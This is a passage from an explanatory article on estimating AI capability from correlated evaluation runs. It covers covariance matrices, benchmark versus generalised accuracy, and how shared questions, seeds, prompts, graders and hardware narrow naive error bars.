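# Estimating an AI system's capability from correlated evaluation runs

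## What does an evaluation score estimate, and what does its error bar mean?

An AI evaluation measures what a system can do by giving it questions or tasks and marking its answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second pass over the same questions gives a slightly different score, and evaluators often average several passes. The average needs an error bar, a range that shows how far it may lie from the quantity of interest. The textbook formula for that range holds only if the errors of the passes are independent, which they seldom are when the passes share questions, a prompt and a grader. Generalised least squares, a standard method for combining measurements with correlated errors, weights the measurements using a table of their error variances and covariances.

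### From a run to a score

A *run* is one pass of the system over a set of questions. The evaluator puts each question in a prompt that also specifies the answer format. The system writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a list of likely continuations. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are, and a number called the *seed* fixes their results. A grader, which may be an answer key, software tests or a second language model, then marks each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The run's score is the average mark.

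The settings affect scores a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many evaluations, uses each model's default temperature and asks for step-by-step reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Over 16 runs, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55%, while Anthropic, its developer, had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

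In symbols, the score of run k is

yₖ = θ + eₖ

where θ is the capability to be estimated, the same in every run, and eₖ is the error of run k. The evaluator sees only yₖ. Any claim about accuracy is therefore a claim about how eₖ would vary if someone repeated the whole evaluation.

### Variance, covariance and the covariance matrix

Suppose θ is 70% and someone repeats the whole evaluation five times. Each repetition consists of three runs on a new set of questions of the same kind. The scores below are invented and shown as percentages.

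| Repetition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 71 | 71 | 71.7 |
| 2 | 71 | 73 | 71 | 71.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 69 | 71 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 67 | 67 | 66 | 66.7 |

The errors of run 1 are 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3. Their *variance* is the average of their squares, (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4. The square root of the variance, 2 points, is the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the score over repetitions of the evaluation.

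The *covariance* of two runs is the average product of their errors. For runs 1 and 2 the products are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 9, which average 3. The covariance is positive because the two runs tend to have errors in the same direction. In the fifth repetition, for example, the questions happened to be hard and all three scores fell. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard errors gives the *correlation*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and here is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75. This value is realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.74 between one model's results on the same problem. Whole runs have the same correlation if they share only the questions and each repetition draws new ones.

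The *covariance matrix*, V, collects all these numbers:

| V | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Run 2** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Run 3** | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The top row shows that the error of run 1 has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3 with each of the errors of runs 2 and 3. The diagonal holds the variances. The matrix is symmetric because the covariance of run 1 with run 2 is the same as that of run 2 with run 1. If the errors were uncorrelated, every entry off the diagonal would be zero, and the standard error of the three-run average would be 1.2 points instead of the 1.8 given by the last column of scores.

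A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, provided the errors are roughly normally distributed (bell-shaped). For one run in the example, that is 3.9 points either way, so a score of 73 gives an interval from 69.1 to 76.9, which contains the true 70. Fourteen of the fifteen scores in the table give intervals that contain 70. The exception is the 66 in the last row, whose interval ends at 69.9. An interval's *coverage* is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value, and for a 95% interval this should be 95% in the long run. The percentage describes the procedure over many repetitions, since any particular interval either contains θ or doesn't.

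Many published error bars are shorter than this. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies commonly plot one standard error either side of the score, which gives only about 68% coverage, and often leave the bar unlabelled. Epoch AI's main charts also show one standard error.

In practice, an evaluator has only one row of the table, and a single row can mislead. The scores in the third row are 70, 69 and 71. Their sample variance is 1, which is also the average over all five rows, but the error of each run has a variance of 4. The difference of 3 is the covariance between the runs' errors. An error common to all three runs shifts their scores equally, so it doesn't affect the differences between them, which are all that the sample variance measures. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language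 models, describes this kind of check. Its developers ran each model three times per benchmark with identical prompts, settings and judges, changing only the seed, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The models are evidently steady on those questions, but the three runs don't measure how much their scores would vary on other questions of the same kind.

### The usual error bar for one run

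With only one run, the evaluator can still get a standard error from the individual marks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for marks of 0 and 1:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. A mark that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), and averaging N independent marks divides the variance by N. For p = 0.70 and N = 500, the variance is 0.21/500 = 0.00042. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.0205 or 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 74%. Halving the error bar requires four times as many questions.

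The formula assumes that the scores are independent, which is true if the evaluator drew each question separately from a very large pool. It fails if the questions came in groups, as in reading tests with several questions on one passage, because a system that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. It also fails if the evaluator pools three runs of 500 questions and enters N = 1,500, because three answers to the same question all depend on how hard it is. In Zhou and colleagues' data, pooling five runs made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

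Even with independent questions, the standard interval is reliable only when the number of questions, N, is fairly large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often the standard interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when a system answers every question correctly, which wrongly implies that a perfect score on 20 questions leaves no uncertainty. For small benchmarks they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that keeps a nonzero width in this case.

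Most benchmark papers use none of these refinements. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. Arawjo puts the share of papers with any statistical test at 16%.

### Two targets for the same data

So far θ has been "the capability", which doesn't specify whether the evaluator wants to measure performance on the test's own questions or on questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes the two. *Benchmark accuracy* is the system's expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is its expected score on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents.

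Let pᵢ be the probability that the system answers question i correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the N questions at hand, and generalised accuracy is the average over the whole population. The average score estimates both, so the point estimate is the same. The errors differ, and the law of total variance shows by how much. For a single mark on a randomly drawn question,

total variance = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

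where E denotes the average over the population. Var(pᵢ) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this system. It is the variance due to *question sampling*, which a different draw of questions would bring out. The second term is the variance due to *answer sampling*: the system may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

Suppose that, for the earlier score of 0.70, three quarters of the total variance of 0.21 per mark comes from differences between questions and the rest from variation in the answers. An error bar for generalised accuracy must include both parts, so with 500 questions the standard error is still 2.0 points. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so only the answer part, 0.0525, counts, and the standard error is √(0.0525/500), or 1.0 point. The usual formula therefore gives an error bar for benchmark accuracy that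 is twice as wide as it should be.

The covariance matrix changes with the target too. In the matrix above, each variance of 4 is the sum of 3 from the questions and 1 from the answers, and the covariances are 3 because all the runs use the same questions. If the target is benchmark accuracy instead, the same runs have variances of 1 and covariances of 0, provided they share no other source of error. Whether two runs have correlated errors therefore depends partly on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

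How the variance divides between questions and answers depends on the benchmark and the system. In Miller's example, pᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the question part is 1/12 and the answer part is 1/6, or two thirds of the total. In Zhou and colleagues' study of programming problems, questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance for the median model. On average, the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so chance had little effect. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the limiting case of a system that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% in every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, yet the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for 500 questions.

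The choice of target can alter a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, compares intervals for a selection of the 22 language models that the agency tested, using GPQA Diamond. The simple formula gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. (Mixed models, a form of regression, narrowed the generalised intervals further at the price of extra assumptions.)

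Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, treats the fixed set of questions as the right target only when the questions themselves are the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Ye would also use it to report performance on a published benchmark or to compare two models on the same problems. Wang's position seems better for most claims about capability, since few people care about 500 particular questions. A system that always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right shows no variation between runs, but its score on another 100 questions from the same source would have a standard error of 5 points.

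Generalised accuracy also has a weakness, because it assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a population, and benchmark authors rarely draw them that way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that treating their problems as a random sample is an idealisation, since the problems were the most recent ones on a website. The wider error bar covers new questions of the same sort, but deciding which questions count as the same sort requires judgement beyond the statistics.

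### Precision and validity

All of this concerns scatter. A score can have very little scatter and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose every run carries the same bias b, so that yₖ = θ + b + eₖ, and the evaluator combines the runs with any weights wₖ that add up to 1. The result is

Σwₖyₖ = θ + b + Σwₖeₖ

Better weights can shrink the last term, but they don't change b. Because b is a constant, it has no variance and doesn't appear in V. Neither a covariance correction nor more runs can remove it.

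Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is the best-known source of such a bias. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models (models before any training as assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after its answer and checked whether it reproduced other test questions and their answers. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, did so for 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average across the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The detected leaks added at most 16.6 points to its average, since the model might have solved some of those questions unaided.

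Bias can also lower a score. In Epoch AI's 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because it often failed to format its answers as required. The 16 runs made the average fairly precise, but it didn't measure knowledge of science. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes errors in both directions on a benchmark of software repairs. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. All the leading models that the company probed could also reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, and this kind of prior exposure can inflate scores.

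Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures the trait it claims to measure. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care about a system's score on a particular mathematics benchmark only as evidence of whether it can do mathematics. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, similarly distinguishes reliability, which an evaluator can study by varying prompts and judges, from validity, which requires outside evidence such as answers known to be correct.

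## Why are the errors of different runs correlated?

Two runs have correlated errors when they share something that affects the score and that would change if someone repeated the whole evaluation. A simple model writes the error of run k as a sum of effects:

eₖ = q + p + g + h + rₖ

Here q comes from the choice of questions, p from the prompt, g from the grader, h from the hardware and software, and rₖ from the run's own random draws. If the effects are independent, the covariance of two runs is the sum of the variances of the effects they share, and the variance of one run is the sum of all five variances. In the earlier matrix, q had a variance of 3, rₖ had a variance of 1, and the other effects were zero.

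As with the questions, whether the other effects count as errors depends on what is being estimated. The prompt effect p is part of θ if the claim is about accuracy with one particular prompt, but it is an error if the claim is about accuracy with any reasonable prompt.

| Source of correlation | Entries of V that change | Target affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions in every run | All rise | Generalised accuracy only |
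| Same prompt in every run | All rise | Both, if the claim covers other prompts |
| New prompt for each run | Diagonal, usually up | Both |
| Same seed in every run | Off-diagonal entries rise | Both |
| New seed for each run, common to its questions | Diagonal, up or down | Both |
| Same grader | All rise | Both, if the claim covers other graders |
| Same hardware and software | All rise | Both, if the claim covers other set-ups |
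| Runs close together in time | Entries for those runs rise | Both |

### Correlation inside a run

The diagonal of V depends on how the questions within a run vary together. If xᵢ is the mark on question i, the variance of the run's score is

Var(yₖ) = (1/N²) [Σᵢ Var(xᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

The usual formula keeps only the first sum. With 500 questions the second sum has almost 250,000 terms, so even tiny covariances matter if they have the same sign. A correlation of 0.001 between every pair of questions would raise the variance by half. Covariances of opposite sign cancel, and if the negative ones outweigh the positive ones, the score varies less than the formula predicts.

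For generalised accuracy, grouping questions by reading passage increases both the variance of each run's error and the covariance between runs' errors, because every run uses the same passages. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this grouping. For benchmark accuracy, the passages are fixed, so the grouping adds no error as long as the system answers each question separately.

### Shared questions

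Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, show how much covariance the questions can produce. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each coding agent on the benchmark's 500 tasks, with identical settings. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between runs.

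The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score, or a variance of 4.3 squared points. The scatter between runs accounts for about 1.0 of this. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, the remaining 3.3 is the covariance between the errors of any two runs, which makes their correlation about 0.77. As before, none of this covariance counts as error when estimating benchmark accuracy.

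### Shared seeds

If every run uses the same seed and the software follows it exactly, every run produces the same answers. The off-diagonal entries of V then equal the diagonal ones, and ten runs contain no more information about either target than one run does.

An evaluator may instead give each run a new seed but use that seed for every question in the run. The runs then remain independent of one another, but the questions within each run are linked through the sampler, the software that chooses each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. At each step, the sampler draws a random number for every possible token from an exponential distribution, divides the token's probability by that number, and chooses the token with the largest result. This samples any single answer correctly, since a token with a probability of 0.3 is chosen 30% of the time. But two questions with the same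 seed receive the same random numbers at the same step.

Suppose the numbers for the answer letters A, B, C and D are 1.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | After division | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.25, 1.00, 0.22, 0.08 | B |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.67, 0.11, 0.08 | B |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.56, 0.17, 0.03, 0.02 | A |

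The small number for B tips the first two questions to B, although A was the likelier answer to both. The system is too sure of the third for the draw to matter. If the right answers to questions 1 and 2 are B and A, the draw gains one mark and loses another. (*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same device on purpose, giving different models the same random numbers in order to compare them.)

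*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) measures the effect in small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The study comprises 15 experiments, each with 30 to 100 runs over the same questions. In twelve, every answer had its own seed. In one, all the questions in a run shared a seed, and in two, they shared a prompt containing five worked examples. Ali drew new examples for each run. Ten of the experiments, including these three, used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The other five used either HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

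A model's knowledge is the same in every run, so it can't explain why the model answers two questions both correctly in some runs and both incorrectly in others. If this pattern appears, the evaluation procedure must have caused it. Ali looks for this pattern as follows.

1. Record the marks in a table with one row per run and one column per question. Keep only the borderline questions, which the model answers correctly in 5% to 95% of the runs, because the others hardly vary.
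2. Compute the correlation between every pair of columns. The result is a square matrix with 1s on its diagonal.
3. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix. The largest is the greatest variance that any weighted sum of the questions can have, when each question has variance 1 and the squared weights add up to 1. If the questions are independent, every true eigenvalue is 1. If n questions all have correlation κ with one another, the largest is 1 + (n − 1)κ.
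4. Allow for noise. With a limited number of runs, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues around 1, up to an edge of about (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of runs. An eigenvalue above the edge is evidence that some questions tend to be right or wrong together. Because the edge is exact only for very large matrices, Ali also compares the largest eigenvalue with those of 1,000 simulated matrices of independent answers.

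The test can detect correlations that are too small to see in any single pair of questions. With 100 runs, chance alone gives a pair a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, which would hide a true correlation of 0.025. But if every pair of Llama-3-8B's 173 borderline questions had a true correlation of 0.025, the largest eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix would be 5.3.

| Experiment (MMLU, 100 runs) | Borderline questions | Edge | Largest eigenvalue | Number above edge |
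|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent draws | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, independent draws | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared prompt | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared prompt | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

None of the twelve experiments with independent draws had an eigenvalue above the edge. The variance between runs in the number of correct borderline answers was also about what independence predicts, at 0.61 to 1.09 times the predicted value.

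Within each run, the shared seed moved answers toward the same letters, and the share of answers going to each letter varied 11.8 times as much from run to run as it would by chance. Yet the variance of the number correct was only 0.83 times the predicted variance, well within the range for independent draws. A run that favoured B gained marks where B was right and lost them elsewhere. The right answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters, which helped the gains and losses cancel. They would probably cancel less well on a test where one letter was right much more often than the others.

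Using the same seed for every question in a run therefore doesn't by itself increase the error of the average score. A shared seed could make the score vary more or less than usual, and an evaluator has to measure the variation to find out which.

### Shared prompts

With the shared prompts, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the worked examples. For instance, it answered C more often when more of the examples had the answer C. The share of its answers going to each letter varied 11.3 times as much as chance predicts, nearly the same as with the shared seed, but this time the variance of the number correct also rose, to 1.51 times the predicted value. That makes the answer-sampling part of the standard error 23% larger. Ali doesn't explain why the gains and losses didn't cancel. Some sets of examples may have helped the model more than others.

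Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but its runs were also correlated through the examples. Two runs that happened to share an example agreed more often on borderline questions than two runs that shared none, and the same was true of Llama-3-8B. This correlation raises the off-diagonal entries for those pairs by an unknown amount, because Ali measured agreement on single questions and not the covariance of whole scores.

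These results come from small models and mainly from multiple-choice questions, and only one experiment used a shared seed. A shared seed may matter less in long written answers, because it affects two answers alike only when they reach the decisive token at the same step. The test also often misses an influence shared by a small group of questions. In Ali's simulations, it detected an influence common to nine questions at most a quarter of the time, even when that influence was fairly strong. It detected a weak influence on all the borderline questions every time when there were 173 of them, but only 47% of the time when there were 43.

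Most evaluators use one prompt for every run, so the prompt's effect is in every entry of V. Adding questions doesn't reduce that effect. In Messing's simulations, the usual interval covered the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the interval shrank while the error from the prompt and the grader stayed the same size. The relative importance of the prompt and the grader varies. In a safety test that Messing analysed, the wording of the prompt mattered far less than the choice of grader.

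### Shared graders

A lenient grader raises the score of every run it marks. If the claim is about correctness in general rather than one grader's opinion, this leniency is an error common to all the runs and affects both targets. The problem mostly concerns human graders and language models acting as judges, because scoring against an exact answer key involves no leniency.

A grader's standard can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose one, call a tie or reject both. They looked only at pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Individual voters also became stricter,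 so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the whole trend.

Human graders' strictness changes over time, so two evaluations they mark in the same month share more error than two they mark a year apart. Different models also share most of this error. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's strictness from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A grader with a constant standard is easier to deal with, at least when the aim is to detect a change, because its biases cancel if it marks the system both before and after the change (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026).

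### Shared hardware and software

Coding agents work inside a container, an isolated environment with limited memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for such agents, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes and didn't change scores significantly. Beyond that, the agent began to succeed with approaches that needed a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on 227 SWE-bench problems, where the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

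All the runs on one computer cluster normally have the same resource limits, so their effect enters every entry of V, and repeating the runs there won't reveal it. Evaluators can correct this by fixing the limits and stating them, which makes them part of θ. Terminal-Bench 4.0 chooses the limits by Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with ample resources first and find a setting that doesn't affect the results.

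Rounding is a subtler source of error. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token. The 12 set-ups differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size (the number of requests handled together). One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation between set-ups of 9 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and 1 point on a 500-problem test. The variation almost disappeared with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

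At temperature 0, an evaluator can repeat a run on one machine, get identical scores and conclude that there is no error, although another machine would give a different score. The errors of such runs are perfectly correlated. With random sampling, rounding seems to act more like independent noise in each run. Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled runs on each of six set-ups, and then 64. For the same reasoning model on AIME'24, the standard deviation between the set-ups' averages fell from 1.7 to 0.4 points. Averaging more runs would not have shrunk a shift common to all the runs on a set-up. The standard deviation also fell for the other three models, though by less for two of them.

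On a commercial server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. In an experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. When the engineers switched to routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't make runs repeatable in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues' agents still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points between runs at that setting. Because other users' requests change from moment to moment, this noise probably adds more to the variances on the diagonal of V than to the covariances.

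### Drift of a served model

Most evaluators reach a commercial model through an endpoint, an internet address that receives prompts and returns answers. Behind that address, the provider can change the model's weights, the precision of its arithmetic, the routing of requests or the hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists these possible changes and reports that the same model was more stable with some providers than with others. Runs before a change share one error and runs after it share another, so the covariances are larger within each group than between the groups.

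Such changes are fairly rare. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and compared the probabilities the models assigned to their first token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At that rate, about one in 60 week-long evaluations on a single endpoint would encounter a change. The method can detect very small changes, so many of the 37 may have had little effect on accuracy.

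Performance may also rise and fall with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score varied by 0.14 between the rhythms' highest and lowest points. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers cut back on computation when demand is high, though they didn't observe this directly. If the rhythms are real, runs within an hour or two of each other share most of their effect, and averaging those runs doesn't remove the shared error.

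The evidence for a rhythm in performance is still limited because it comes from one problem and one model. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that pass rates changed with the time of day but didn't measure this. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a five-day test of GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task, in which responses were faster at the weekend but average performance stayed fairly stable.

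## How far off is an error bar that treats runs as independent?

The size of the error depends on how many runs are averaged and how strongly their errors are correlated. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is 1.9 times what an evaluator gets by treating the errors as uncorrelated. If the evaluator also estimates the variance of a run from the spread of the ten scores, the factor rises to 2.3.

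### The variance of an average

Suppose an evaluator averages n runs. Each run's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of all the entries of V, and averaging divides it by n². V has n diagonal entries equal to σ² and n(n − 1) other entries equal to ρσ², so

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

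In the earlier three-run matrix, the diagonal entries add up to 12 and the off-diagonal entries to 18. The variance of the average is therefore 30/9 = 3.3, and its square root is the standard error of 1.8 points found before.

The pairs needn't all have the same correlation. If the runs have equal variances, ρ can be the average over all pairs, which is how Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use the formula. It can also be rearranged as

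variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

More runs shrink the second term but not the first, which is the variance of the error that all the runs share.

A negative ρ would make the naive error bar too long. But ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), because the variance of an average can't be negative, and this limit approaches zero as n grows. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, conclude that a correlation that stays the same for any number of runs must be zero or positive. If σ is right, the naive error bar for such runs is therefore never too long.

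### The design effect and the effective number of runs

Dividing the true variance by the naive σ²/n gives the *design effect*, 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups, such as households. The design effect is a ratio of variances, so the naive error bar is too short by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The *effective number of runs* is n divided by the design effect:

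effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten runs are worth 5.3 independent runs if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.1, and 2.7 if it is 0.3. As the number of runs grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so runs with a correlation of 0.3 can never be worth more than 3.3 independent ones. At the median correlation in Zhou and colleagues' data, the limit is about 1.3.

Language models that act as graders can be nearly as repetitive. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer under each of three prompts. On the easier of two sets of answers, ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the benchmark's standard prompt, the least correlated model had a ρ of 0.50 and the most correlated had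 a ρ of 0.89. If those correlations stayed the same, going from ten judgements to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89 for the least correlated model and by less than 0.01 for the most correlated. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar ceiling when they trained models repeatedly on five tasks. They compared full repetitions, which redid everything including the search for good training settings, with repetitions that skipped the search. When they changed only the model's random starting weights, precision levelled off at that of about two full repetitions, even in the best case. When they also changed the data split and the other random choices, the ceiling rose to between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. Varying more things adds noise, but it also makes the runs less alike, which can matter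 more for the precision of the average.

### How often the interval contains the true value

The naive 95% interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors on either side of the average. In true standard errors, that is 1.96 divided by the square root of the design effect. For ten runs with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and its square root is 1.92, so the interval extends 1.02 true standard errors on each side. A normally distributed error falls within that range 69% of the time. The table gives the coverage for other cases, assuming the evaluator knows σ.

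| Correlation ρ | Runs n | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 92.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 84.5% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 58.0% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 87.9% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 69.2% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15.7 | 3.2 | 37.9% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 78.5% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7.75 | 1.3 | 51.9% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 37.75 | 1.3 | 25.0% |

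Adding runs lowers the naive interval's coverage, although it makes the average slightly more accurate. Suppose σ is 2 points and ρ is 0.1. Going from 10 runs to 50 narrows the naive interval from ±1.2 points to ±0.6. The correct interval narrows only from ±1.7 points to ±1.3, because most of the remaining error is common to all the runs. With enough runs, the naive interval shrinks almost to a point at the true value plus the shared error.

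### Why the spread between runs hides the shared error

In practice, many evaluators calculate σ from the scores of the runs. This makes the error bar shorter still, because the spread between runs misses any error they share, as the invented table of repetitions showed. The sample variance S² of the scores is half the average squared difference between the scores of two runs. The difference between two scores has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ), so on average

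S² = σ²(1 − ρ)

The error bar S/√n is therefore too small by a factor of about

√{[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(1 − ρ)}

For n = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this is √(3.7/0.7) = 2.3, compared with 1.9 when the evaluator knows σ. When statisticians estimate σ from a few observations, they usually replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one, which is 2.26 for ten runs. Even with the larger multiplier, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 65% of the time, according to the exact distribution that Nadeau and Bengio derive for normal errors.

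The scores from the ten runs of the DeepSWE-preview agent on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of S/√10, or 0.3 points. But the choice of tasks contributes a variance of 3.3, which doesn't shrink with more runs. For accuracy on new tasks of the same kind, the standard error of the ten-run average is √(3.3 + 0.1), or 1.8 points, nearly six times as large.

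S/√n can be exactly right for benchmark accuracy, because answer sampling is then the only error that counts. This requires that the runs share nothing except the questions, which is hard to check. Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider might save its first answer to a problem and return it for every later request. The runs would then agree perfectly, and the estimated error would wrongly be zero. In the team's data, this would look the same as a very consistent model.

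A better formula applied to the same scores doesn't solve the problem. Nadeau and Bengio studied cross-validation, in which a researcher repeatedly trains a model on a random part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. The runs have correlated errors because they all reuse one dataset. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no general formula based on the test results can give an estimate of the average's variance that is both unbiased and never negative. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) relies on the same result and calls the shared part of the variance irreducible. One dataset contains only one draw of the shared error, so it can't show how much that error varies.

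If ρ is available from another source, the correction is easy. Nadeau and Bengio replace the usual S²/n with

S²[1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

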